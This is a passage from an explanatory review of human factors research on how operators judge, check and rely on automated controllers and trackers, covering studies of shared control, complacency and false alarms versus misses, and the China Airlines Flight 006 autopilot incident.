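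The fast loop uses only the current error, while the slow loop requires a comparison between the error with the automation and the error without it. The screen can show only one of these at a time. If an operator using an automatic controller has a root-mean-square error of 1 cm, the screen looks the same whether the operator's error alone would have been 3 cm, in which case the controller is a great help, or 0.5 cm, in which case it is making things worse.

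The cause of an error can be just as hard to see. In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same object together, often by blending their commands:

commanded position = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

The robot's share of control, γ, runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Their errors combine in the same proportions. When γ is 0.5, an error of 1 cm could mean that the robot is 2 cm off and the person is exactly right, or the reverse. A pursuit display doesn't help, because the person and the robot move the same cursor. It is easier to tell whose error it is when software tracks some targets and the person tracks the rest, because each then makes separate, visible errors.

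Accurate corrections can hide a fault in the automation. If the robot is 2 cm too far to the right and γ is 0.5, the person can cancel the error by holding the handle 2 cm too far to the left. The fast loop has then fully corrected the error, so the screen shows no error and only the person's extra effort would reveal the problem.

An operator can sometimes get the missing comparison by switching the automation off for half a minute. This is much easier than hiring applicants at random, but the comparison is fair only if the task is equally hard both times. Suppose an automatic controller with an ωc of 3 handles a calm period in which ωi is 0.5, and the operator, with an ωc of 4, takes over when ωi rises to 1. By the rule of thumb, the controller's error is about 10% of the target's movement and the operator's is 14%. The controller looks better, although the operator would do better in the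 same conditions. Operators who take over only when the task gets harder will therefore tend to underrate themselves.

Operators' manual control skills also get worse when they aren't used, as Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*. A formerly skilled operator who has spent months watching a controller may therefore send the process swinging back and forth when they take over. They may then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. A short manual trial shows what the operator can do today but may underestimate what they could do after some practice.

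### Trust and error in shared control

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, used this kind of blending to study trust. Twenty-four people used a handle to guide a robot arm in the next room along a curved path, while a screen showed the arm's position and a moving target. Each run lasted ten seconds. The study mainly compared a robot share of 20% with one of 80%. Participants weren't told the share, but they noticed the difference. With the higher share, their root-mean-square error fell from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm and they reported more trust in the robot. Across both conditions, people tended to report more trust when their error was smaller (a correlation of −0.56).

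The experiment can't show that people used the error to judge how much the robot deserved their trust. The researchers set the robot's share of control, and raising it both reduced the error and increased trust. Combining the two conditions would therefore produce a correlation even if trust and error were unrelated within each condition. The robot was also accurate throughout, so the experiment never tested whether trust would fall if the robot became inaccurate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have felt more comfortable when performance was better. Since participants couldn't choose how much control to give the robot, the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

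Even a perfect correlation would not show that trust was well calibrated. Suppose three robots succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and people expect them to succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time. Expectations rise linearly with performance, so the correlation is 1, but people expect the worst robot to succeed far more often than it does. Lee and See would call this poor resolution.

The blending formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the participants' error the robot masked. If the robot made no errors, the participants' hands were about 2.7 cm off when it had a 20% share (2.16 / 0.8) and 4.2 cm off when it had an 80% share (0.83 / 0.2). Participants may have steered less carefully with more help, since a robot with an 80% share reduces any hand error to a fifth of its size on the screen. A small lag in the robot arm could also explain the difference.

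### Aviators who could choose

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators track a target, monitor systems, handle communications and manage resources at the same time on a simulator. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and they received a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

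Aviators who used the automation more got better scores, with about 1.06 more points for each additional 10 percentage points of time it was on. Because they chose when to use it, differences between people or between moments in a trial could explain part of this link. But the prompts appeared when performance was already poor, which should have made the automation look less helpful than it was.

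Without any prompt, they handed over tracking in 51 of the group's 68 trials, compared with 59 for managing resources, 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Yet their use of automation was not related to how much they said they trusted it, whether they were asked about technology in general or about the trial they had just finished.

The aviators also did not use the 90% reliable automation significantly more than the 70% reliable kind. The slow loop may not have been working, or the aviators' choices may have been sensible. Someone with three other jobs to do may benefit from automation that is right only 70% of the time, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators found both kinds good enough. To decide between these explanations, the researchers would need to know how well each aviator would have done without help under the same load. With only 17 aviators, the study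 could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers lowered reliability by adjusting how quickly and how precisely the automation responded, so the aviators may have seen slightly worse control instead of obvious failures.

### When a controller hides a growing fault

An automatic controller can use its own fast feedback loop to remove an error before anyone sees it. Bainbridge warned that this can "camouflage" a failure, because the controller keeps cancelling the effects of a growing fault and the operator sees no trend until it is too late to regain control. Bainbridge recommended that automation also check for unusual changes in the process, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Failure is harder to notice in a machine that gets gradually worse under strain, though this is often seen as a strength in people.

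China Airlines Flight 006 shows how quickly this can become dangerous. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at about 41,000 feet near San Francisco with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate, but it could not use the rudder or turn the wheel more than 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder data come from the official US investigation, the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

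| Time | Control wheel | Angle of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the angle of the wings barely changed while the autopilot turned the wheel as far as it could. Sixty-seven seconds after the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft was banked 64 degrees to the right. It then rolled all the way over and dived, and the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

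The crew knew that the engine had failed, and they could see that the aircraft was slowing down. The position of the control wheel showed how close the autopilot was to its limit, but the wings stayed nearly level, and someone watching only their angle would have seen little wrong until the autopilot had no control left. A pilot flying by hand would have had to keep turning the wheel further, or use the rudder, and so could hardly have missed how much correction the aircraft needed.

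### Lane keeping

Steering assistance creates the same problems in ordinary driving. At low to moderate speeds, the angle of the steering wheel sets how fast a car changes direction, so steering resembles the task in which the pilot's stick set the object's speed. A driver can correct a drift quickly. But when the driver and the assistance are both steering, it is hard to tell from a car in the middle of its lane what either would do alone. If a tyre slowly lost air and pulled the car to one side, the assistance might cancel the pull, and the driver would miss an early sign of the leak.

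Another difficulty is that most driving is easy. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that experience with an automated car depends on the range of situations a driver has met, not the distance driven. A driver whose car has only held its lane through wide motorway bends is still inexperienced, even after many such bends.

A driver who treats all bends alike can learn too little from a failure on a sharp one. In the Bayesian formula, with a prior of 0.9 and S at 10, 1,000 successes raise the expected accuracy to 0.999, and a failure on the first sharp bend then lowers it only to 0.998. The driver needs a separate estimate for sharp bends, but has only one outcome to base it on.

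A small road study that Walker and colleagues describe found that drivers can forget a system's limits if they don't encounter them while driving. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, read about it in the owner's manual. They then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much.

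A driver who uses lane keeping on a good motorway builds up a record of uneventful drives, much as a driver with cruise control does. After two months of watching the system work, the driver may know less about where it fails than on the day they read the manual.

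## Do people hand the right number of targets to an automatic tracker?

When a person and an automatic tracker follow different targets, it is easier to tell which of them made an error than when they steer the same object. The person can also hand over or take back one target at a time, instead of switching the automation on or off. So if visible outcomes can correct misplaced reliance, they should do so in this kind of task.

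*Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998) reports two experiments on such a task, run at a Canadian defence laboratory.

### How the tracker worked

Participants used a simulated display like a ship's radar, with their own ship in the centre. Every 40 seconds, a table beside the display listed a new set of signals with the direction, distance and strength of each. Some signals came from targets such as other vessels, and some were noise, which was always weak and disappeared after one or two updates. Participants took one target at a time, worked out which signal showed its new position, and used a mouse to link that signal to the marker at the target's last known position.

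They could also assign any target they had already found to the tracker. At each update, the tracker processed only the signals inside an ellipse around the target's last position. It calculated a probability for each one that depended on the signal's distance from the marker, and linked the most probable signal to the marker if that probability passed a threshold.

The tracker could fail in two ways. It lost a target when no signal qualified, which happened most often with fast or erratic targets that had left the ellipse. It made a wrong match when it linked a marker to noise or to another target's signal. A larger ellipse meant fewer lost targets but more wrong matches.

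Lost targets were easy to see because their markers kept an X until someone linked them to a signal. A wrongly matched marker looked like a correct one, except that the trail of its last five positions might have an odd kink.

In the first experiment, a window above the display graphed a score from 0 to 100 for the last ten updates, or just under seven minutes. The score depended on the share of targets updated correctly and the share of noise signals mistaken for targets. The window showed the participant's score when the participant's signal table was open and the tracker's score when the tracker's table was open, so participants could never see both scores at the same time.

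### Good averages, divided users

Eight people, five of them military personnel, took part in the first experiment. Each completed 15 runs, most of them 20 minutes long, with up to eight targets at once. McFadden and colleagues varied the tracker's reliability by changing the size of the ellipse. They told participants to use the tracker as much or as little as they liked, but didn't tell them how reliable it would be on each run. In the baseline condition the ellipse was so small that the tracker never followed a moving target.

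Nobody assigned all eight targets at every update, so McFadden and colleagues used the available data to estimate how many of the eight each tracker would have followed correctly.

| Tracker | Estimated reliability | Targets tracked by person and tracker together |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (not working) | – | 66% |
| Low reliability | 53% | 80% |
| Moderate reliability | 70% | 89% |
| High reliability | 78% | 92% |

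The final rise, from 89% to 92%, was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Better trackers also saved time. Participants made their last action 35 seconds into each 40-second update in the baseline condition, but before the 20-second mark with the best tracker.

Four of the eight people consistently gave the tracker fewer targets than it could handle, and the other four gave it more. These errors largely cancelled out, so average use was close to what the trackers could handle, at 55% of targets for the 53% tracker and 73% for the 70% tracker. At most one of the eight followed the pattern McFadden and colleagues had expected, under-using the worst tracker and over-using the best.

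The four light users started each run by assigning most of their targets to the tracker, then cut back. The four heavy users kept their use steady during a run, although they used better trackers more. The two groups tracked about the same share of targets when the tracker worked, but light users tracked about 20% more targets than heavy users when it didn't, so they needed less help. This fits Lee and Moray's earlier finding that people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves.

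It is therefore hard to say that either group chose the wrong number. Matching use to reliability is no better a standard here than it is for decision aids. If participants have time to recover lost targets, it may be better to assign every target to the tracker and correct its errors. McFadden and colleagues note that participants could update a lost target without penalty. The main drawbacks of assigning too many targets were the extra mouse clicks needed for recovery and unnoticed wrong matches.

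### Wrong matches that nobody fixed

Heavy and light users differed most in their wrong matches. The table gives these as percentages, separately for the person and the tracker.

| Tracker | Heavy users: own | Heavy users: tracker's | Light users: own | Light users: tracker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Low reliability | 3.0% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Moderate reliability | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
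| High reliability | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Among light users, total wrong matches fell from 5.7% in the baseline condition to 1.8% with the best tracker. Among heavy users, the total barely changed, from 4.8% to 4.5%, because the tracker's wrong matches replaced the users' own. The difference between the groups was largest in a scenario where targets passed close to each other. There, the best tracker's wrong matches came to 10.9% for heavy users and 2.3% for light users.

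Heavy users had 3.6 times as many wrong matches by the tracker as light users. They gave the tracker more targets, and so more chances to make mistakes, but this can't explain the whole difference. Average use of the best tracker was close to its reliability of 78%, so even if heavy users had assigned it every target, light users would have assigned it about 56%. Heavy users therefore assigned at most 1.8 times as many targets as light users.

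The rest of the difference probably comes from how long the errors lasted. Suppose two targets pass each other halfway through a run of 30 updates and the tracker swaps their markers. It still follows both targets, but each now has the other's marker and counts as wrong at every later update. A run with eight targets has about 240 target positions. An unnoticed swap makes 30 of them wrong (12.5%), while a swap the participant fixes at the next update makes only 2 wrong (0.8%). One unnoticed swap per run would be enough to produce an error rate like the heavy users' 10.9%.

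Participants could have detected a swap from the feedback window. If the tracker was following all eight targets perfectly, a swap would cut its share of correct updates from 100% to 75%. But participants had to open the tracker's table to see this, and the score didn't show which targets were wrong. Even the best tracker often lost targets, so a low score was not unusual. Participants usually had time to check, finishing with about 20 seconds to spare. McFadden and colleagues conclude that heavy users failed to monitor a tracker that seemed reliable, perhaps because they understood the situation less well.

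Enlarging the ellipse made the tracker more reliable, but it also replaced some visible failures with wrong matches, which are harder to see. Someone watching the screen might count wrong matches as successes. Counted that way, the three trackers were 55%, 76% and 85% reliable instead of 53%, 70% and 78%, so the gap between apparent and actual reliability grew from 2 percentage points to 7.

With only four people in each group, the overall difference in wrong matches between heavy and light users was not statistically significant. The pattern plausibly explains how feedback can fail, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

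### When the tracker got worse

The second experiment tested whether people would use the tracker less if it became less reliable. Twenty people tracked either six or eight targets. Half used an 89% reliable tracker for two days and then a 60% reliable one for two days, and the other half used them in the opposite order. Participants did not see the score window during these sessions, but they could still see which targets the tracker had lost.

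| Group (five people each) | Use of 89% tracker | Use of 60% tracker | Targets tracked with 89% tracker | Targets tracked with 60% tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six targets, better tracker first | 94.0% | 79.7% | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| Six targets, worse tracker first | 80.0% | 77.6% | 96.2% | 91.9% |
| Eight targets, better tracker first | 97.5% | 83.2% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Eight targets, worse tracker first | 95.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 80.3% |

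McFadden and colleagues expected people who were used to the better tracker to use it less when it got worse, especially if they had only six targets. Only two of the ten clearly did, reducing their use by half or more. One person who started with the worse tracker increased their use by 30% when it improved. The other 17 people used both trackers about equally. They made up for the worse tracker's failures by working longer, making their last action 25 to 29 seconds into each update instead of 11 to 16.

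This may have been sensible, even though it looks like a failure to learn from outcomes. Suppose a person has six targets and gets almost all right when following three or fewer, but struggles with more. The table shows how many targets the person and an automatic tracker would get right together, on average, if neither could recover targets the other lost.

| Targets the person keeps | Person gets right | Total with 60% tracker | Total with 80% tracker | Total with 95% tracker |
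|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.40 | 5.20 | **5.80** |
| 3 | 2.9 | **4.70** | **5.30** | 5.75 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 5.30 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.45 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

A person should keep another target only if that adds more to the number they track correctly than the tracker would add by taking it. Here the third target adds 0.9 and the fourth adds 0.5, so the person should keep three with any tracker between 50% and 90% reliable. A drop in reliability from 89% to 60% makes the results worse but doesn't change the best split. Participants in the second experiment kept far fewer than half of their targets, but they could also recover targets the tracker lost, which makes it worthwhile to assign more targets to the tracker.

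People with eight targets used the 60% tracker for about 83% of them, far more than people in the first experiment used the 53% or 70% tracker. McFadden and colleagues suggest that this was because they made the tracker worse in a different way in the second experiment. In the first, they shrank the ellipse, so the tracker repeatedly lost the same fast or erratic targets and people could learn not to hand those over. In the second, they kept the ellipse large and raised the threshold for a match, which made the losses harder to predict. But they also removed the score window, and the two experiments can't show which change mattered more.

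In the eight-target groups, people who used the tracker more also tended to have more targets tracked, with correlations of 0.80 for the better tracker and 0.87 for the worse one. Greater use may have improved their results, or slower participants may have had too little time to reassign the targets the tracker lost.

### A partner that never makes mistakes

More recent experiments use multiple object tracking and a computer partner that is always right. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), each trial began with 19 circles on a screen, six of them marked as targets. The participant chose how many targets to follow. All the circles then turned the same colour and moved for 11 seconds, and the participant clicked on the chosen targets. Participants gained a point for each correct click and lost one for each wrong click. They did 25 trials alone and then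 50 with the computer, which followed every target they had not chosen.

When the computer tracks perfectly, people score highest by handing over all six targets, but few came close to doing so. In one experiment, 26 people who knew nothing about the computer's accuracy followed an average of 3.42 targets when working alone and 2.68 when working with the computer. In another, 26 people who were told beforehand that it was perfect went from 3.35 to 2.19. The difference between 2.68 and 2.19 was small enough to be chance, but the data gave almost no evidence for or against a real difference.

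The participants who kept some targets for themselves did not generally doubt the computer. Of the 26 who learned that it was perfect, 25 later said that it could follow at least six targets. Wahn and colleagues suggest that people may have kept targets to avoid boredom or because they felt they should do the task they had come to do.

Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people’s willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, tested these explanations by offering participants a second task. Those who handed all six targets to the computer could solve a puzzle on paper while it tracked them. In two of the three experiments, participants earned 10 cents for each correct puzzle but lost 5 euros if tracking accuracy fell below 90%.

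| Told the computer was perfect? | Paid for puzzles? | Trials in which people handed over all six targets |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 51% |
| Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | No | 57% |

People handed over many more targets than in the 2023 study. Those who learned that the computer was perfect handed over all six targets more often than those who had to judge it for themselves. The second group didn't hand over more as the experiment went on, even though the computer was right every time. After 50 trials, only 16 of the 26 people in that group thought the computer could follow at least six targets.

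Their doubts are understandable, because after each trial participants saw which circles the computer had selected, but not that its selections were always correct. To check, they had to track some of the computer's targets themselves, either in addition to their own or instead of solving the puzzle. In the 2023 study, 19% of those who knew nothing about the computer's accuracy said they had tried this, but they stopped after a few trials.

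Fairness can also affect how people divide the targets. In *Play fair*, Wahn and Wiese used the same task but told participants that their partner was a person in another room. Of the 24 participants in the analysis, 18 said they had tried to split the targets equally to be fair. They also gave this supposed person easier sets of targets than other participants had given the computer. People with this aim could not learn from a score that an equal split was a mistake, because a higher score was not their only goal.

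### Did feedback really make no difference?

*The Role of Feedback in Cognitive Offloading during Human-Computer Collaboration* (Trierweiler, Wiese and Wahn, 2025) tested whether showing people the results would make them hand over more targets. Twenty-six people did the same task with a computer they knew was perfect, and saw the team's total score after every trial. The paper compared them with the 26 people from the 2023 study who also knew the computer was perfect but never saw a team score.

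Both groups handed targets to the tracker, and feedback did not significantly change how many. The Bayes factor was 3.83 in favour of no effect, so the data were 3.83 times as likely if feedback had no effect as under the alternative that Trierweiler and colleagues tested. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 79% sure that feedback had no effect.

That is modest evidence, and it doesn't rule out a fairly large effect of feedback. If the number of targets handed over varied as much between people as it did in 2023, feedback could have changed that number by around half a target per trial, compared with an average of only about one target handed over.

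Scores also had little room to improve. The average team score was 5.84 out of 6 with feedback and 5.78 without it. Someone at the lower average would gain only 0.22 points per trial by handing over every target, or 11 points over all 50 trials. People can usually follow two or three targets with few errors, so most saw near-perfect scores while tracking some targets themselves and had little reason to change how many they handed over.

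Feedback could not teach participants anything about the computer either, because they already knew it was perfect. They could still learn about their own performance from it, since any missing point had to be their own fault. They also knew that handing over everything would produce a perfect score, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they kept targets for themselves. Trierweiler and colleagues propose low stakes and boredom, which are better explanations, especially since many people handed over everything when they had a puzzle to solve.

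Another weakness of the comparison is that Trierweiler and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. The people who saw feedback were students in Berlin who took part for course credit, while the earlier group were students in Bochum who received 10 euros. The average ages were 34 and 27. The groups performed similarly when working alone, scoring 2.68 and 2.85 points per trial, but they may still have differed in how bored they were or how much they wanted a high score.

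Other experiments that Trierweiler and colleagues describe had mixed results. In one by Weis and Kunde, people could rotate an object mentally or on a screen. Feedback led them to choose the more accurate method more often, but not the faster one. In another, Grinschgl and colleagues gave people false feedback about their performance on a memory task. The feedback changed how well they thought they had done but not how much they relied on outside help.

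The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that a team score helps people little when they already know that their partner is perfect and are doing nearly as well as possible, but we can infer little from it about a tracker that makes mistakes. Wahn and Schmitz suggest testing a partner that makes errors, since people might stop handing over targets after seeing the errors or might never notice them.

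### Team scores and separate scores

If the tracker can make mistakes, the team's score may not show whether a person should hand over more targets or fewer. Suppose a person keeps three of six targets and the team gets five right. The score is the same whether the person or the tracker lost the sixth target, but handing over more might help in the first case and keeping more might help in the second.

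Separate scores show who made the error, but they can also lead a person to keep too many targets. In the invented example, a person who keeps four targets gets 3.4 of them right, or 85%, while the 80% tracker handles the other two. The person seems better than the tracker and might decide to keep a fifth. But the fourth target adds only 0.5 to the person's total, and the tracker would add 0.8 with that target. The person should hand one over, because the useful comparison is how much each would add with one more target, which average scores don't show.

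The team score averages 5.0 when the person keeps four targets and 5.3 when they keep three, so it reflects this difference if they try both splits. As with other selective feedback, people learn nothing about splits they never try. Scores also vary from trial to trial. If each target is an independent success or failure, it would take about 60 trials of each split to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. The experiments with a computer partner had only 50 joint trials in total.

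*Predicting group benefits in joint multiple object tracking* (Wahn, König and Kingstone, 2023) analysed eight experiments with 128 pairs of people. Each pair tried to find as many of six targets as possible, with the partners selecting targets independently and without talking. Depending on the experiment, they saw their individual scores, their team score, each other's selections, some combination of these, or nothing. Pairs gained more from working together if they saw the team score or each other's selections, but individual scores made no significant difference.

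This is because these pairs could waste effort by following the same targets. If each partner finds three targets, the team has found six if they are all different, but only five if one is shared. Each partner scores three either way, so the individual scores don't show the overlap, but the team score does. Seeing each other's selections shows it more directly, and many pairs learned to divide the screen into left and right halves.

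Wahn, Kingstone and König (2017), in *Two Trackers Are Better than One*, found that pairs coordinated sooner when they saw both scores and selections. These pairs began to do reliably better than two people working independently after about 16 trials, compared with about 35 for pairs who saw only scores and 56 for pairs who saw only selections. All three groups eventually reached similar levels.

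An automatic tracker follows only the targets that a person assigns to it. Their team score is the sum of two separate scores, and it doesn't show which of them made the mistakes. To learn whether to hand over one more target, the person would need to see how the tracker would have done with the targets they kept. Software could show this by running the tracker on every target in the background. The person would still have to try different splits to find out how many targets they could follow well.

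## What happens when tracking competes with checking the automation?

People using the best tracker in McFadden and colleagues' first experiment had about 20 seconds to spare in every 40, so they could easily check its score. Drivers, pilots and drone operators often have no such spare time, and have to take their eyes or hands off something else to find out whether an automated system is right.

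Psychologists study this conflict with dual-task experiments, in which a person tracks by hand while an imperfect automated aid watches for faults or threats. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, a task known as compensatory tracking. Meanwhile, an automated detector searched four photographs from simulated drones for a human figure and called out "Danger" if it found one. Participants could view only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second.

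A person can depend on such a detector by acting when the alarm sounds (compliance) or by not checking while it is quiet (reliance on silence). Du and colleagues counted either one only when the person didn't look at the photographs first.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it is expected to gain more points than it loses. Du and colleagues' scoring rules make this easy to calculate. Each trial lasted ten seconds and was worth up to 10 points for tracking and 5 for detection. Participants earned 5 points for correctly reporting no threat, and 5 points minus half a point for each second they took to report a real one. A wrong answer earned no detection points.

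Suppose checking the automation lowers a person's tracking score by 1 point. Someone who checks before reporting a real threat reports it after three seconds and earns 3.5 points, while someone who doesn't check reports it after half a second and earns 4.75.

Du and colleagues used one detector that was right in 74% of trials and another that was right in 90%. In 50 trials, the less accurate one stayed silent 26 times and missed 2 threats. Checking every time it was silent would earn 3.5 extra points for each missed threat and nothing the other 24 times, an average gain of 0.27 points per check. It also gave 24 alarms, of which 13 were real. Reporting them all unchecked would earn an average of 2.57 points per alarm, and checking them all would earn 4.19, a gain of 1.61.

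| Signal | Chance that it is wrong | Average gain from a check | Worth 1 point of tracking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, 74% detector | 8% | 0.27 | No |
| Silence, 90% detector | 3% | 0.11 | No |
| Alarm, 74% detector | 46% | 1.61 | Yes |
| Alarm, 90% detector | 22% | 0.14 | No |

When checking takes this much away from tracking, a person should check every alarm from the weaker detector and nothing else. It is sensible not to check when that detector is silent, even though the person then misses both threats. Acting on its alarms without checking them would be over-reliance.

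If each missed threat also deducted 50 points, each check made while the detector is silent would gain an average of 4.1 points with the weaker detector and 1.7 with the better one. Never checking during silences would then be over-reliance with either detector.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

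After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made the first group complacent, meaning they watched the automation less closely than they should have.

A likely reason is that steady automation produces few of the surprises that change a person's estimate under the delta rule. When a routine keeps performing well, the estimate settles, and people turn their attention to the tracking and fuel tasks, which always need correcting. By contrast, people keep finding new reasons to doubt a routine that gets worse every 20 minutes. Steadiness may matter more than quality here, because the constant condition included both low and high reliability.

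When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could therefore recognise failures, but missed them when the tracking and fuel tasks took up their attention. Feedback on a screen can't correct misplaced reliance if people have no attention to spare for it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

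### Does a missed failure prove too little checking?

Someone can check an automated system often enough and still miss a failure. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds and a pilot looks at the gauge every 20 seconds, the pilot will miss half of all faults. But the pilot is still checking often enough if looking more often would harm the flying by more than the extra detections are worth. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call such behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

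To show complacency, researchers need to know how often people checked the automation and how often they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to any departure from it. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, the results were mixed. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for how they monitored it, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

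*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring, as expected, but they were also worse at tracking. If they had only shifted their attention from monitoring to tracking, they should have tracked better. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with everyday lapses, such as not noticing road signs, and at 0.60 with proneness to boredom. The questionnaire may therefore measure general inattention as much as excessive trust in machines.

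Gawron also describes experiments by Riley, who asked people to correct a drifting marker while sorting characters into letters and numbers. They could hand the sorting to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. About 35% of the students used it under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and use didn't fall after the system failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third used the system throughout a period of failure. They may have been over-relying on it, but mistaking a letter for a number in an experiment has no serious consequences, so checking may not have seemed worth the effort.

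### False alarms and misses

An aid that gives false alarms can affect people differently from one that misses faults, even if both are wrong equally often. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two kinds of error in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a button if the gauge left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alarm for these faults. The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect. After each 30-second trial, the screen flashed green for a correct answer or red for a wrong one.

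The last column gives d′, a measure of how well people told faults from normal readings. Someone who was only guessing would score 0.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Average response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

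People with the miss-prone aid adapted much as they should have. Its alarms were always right, and people responded to them in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. It often gave no alarm when there was a fault, so they kept looking at the gauge and caught 95% of the faults it missed. Checking the gauge more often made their tracking worse. In the seconds before any fault or alarm, their average tracking error was 182, compared with 98 to 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none.

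The false-alarm-prone aid lowered compliance, as expected. People took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alarms, apparently because they read the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of its false alarms. They also seemed to rely less on the aid's silence, although it never missed a fault. Their tracking error before any alarm was 243, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. Chance could explain the difference from the miss-prone group's 182, but could not easily explain the difference from the perfect-aid group.

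Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable. A person can recognise a false alarm as soon as they check it, but may not discover a miss until the trial ends. If so, what people learn from an error depends partly on how visible it is, not only on what it shows about the aid.

People may also have looked early to prepare for the next alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so someone tracking in silence could be 90% sure that they would soon have to read the gauge. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because these people were slower to respond once the alarm sounded. They also found the same poor tracking in trials without an alarm, but that doesn't rule out preparation, since participants couldn't know in advance that no alarm would come.

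People with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worse and detected faults less well than people with no aid. They would apparently have done better to ignore the aid, but a green or red flash after every trial didn't lead them to. The flash gave feedback only on the gauge task, so they couldn't learn from it how much their extra looks at the gauges hurt their tracking. The analysis included only seven or eight people per group.

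### How checking changes over an hour

Dixon and colleagues told people what kind of errors to expect. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, tested whether people could learn this from outcomes alone. Participants drove a simulated harvester for an hour while a collision-avoidance system warned them of deer. They also used arrow keys to stop a drifting square from reaching the edge of a box. To look outside for deer, they had to hold down the space bar, which disabled the arrow keys until they released it.

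Sanchez divided the hour into 240 periods of 15 seconds. The system was right in 95.4% of them and wrong in the other 11. Half the participants got ten false alarms followed by one miss, and the other half got ten misses followed by one false alarm. Participants lost one acre of crop for each error of either type they failed to catch, and a message about the collision immediately appeared on the screen.

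The table shows how often younger adults looked outside when the errors were spread over the whole hour. The figures are approximate because they come from trend lines that Sanchez fitted to each half-hour, with ten people in each group.

| Group and signal | Looked at the start | Looked after 30 minutes | Looked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms: during silence | 96% | 18% | 31% |
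| Mostly false alarms: during alarms | 99% | 76% | 83% |
| Mostly misses: during silence | 83% | 67% | 65% |
| Mostly misses: during alarms | 92% | 70% | 12% |

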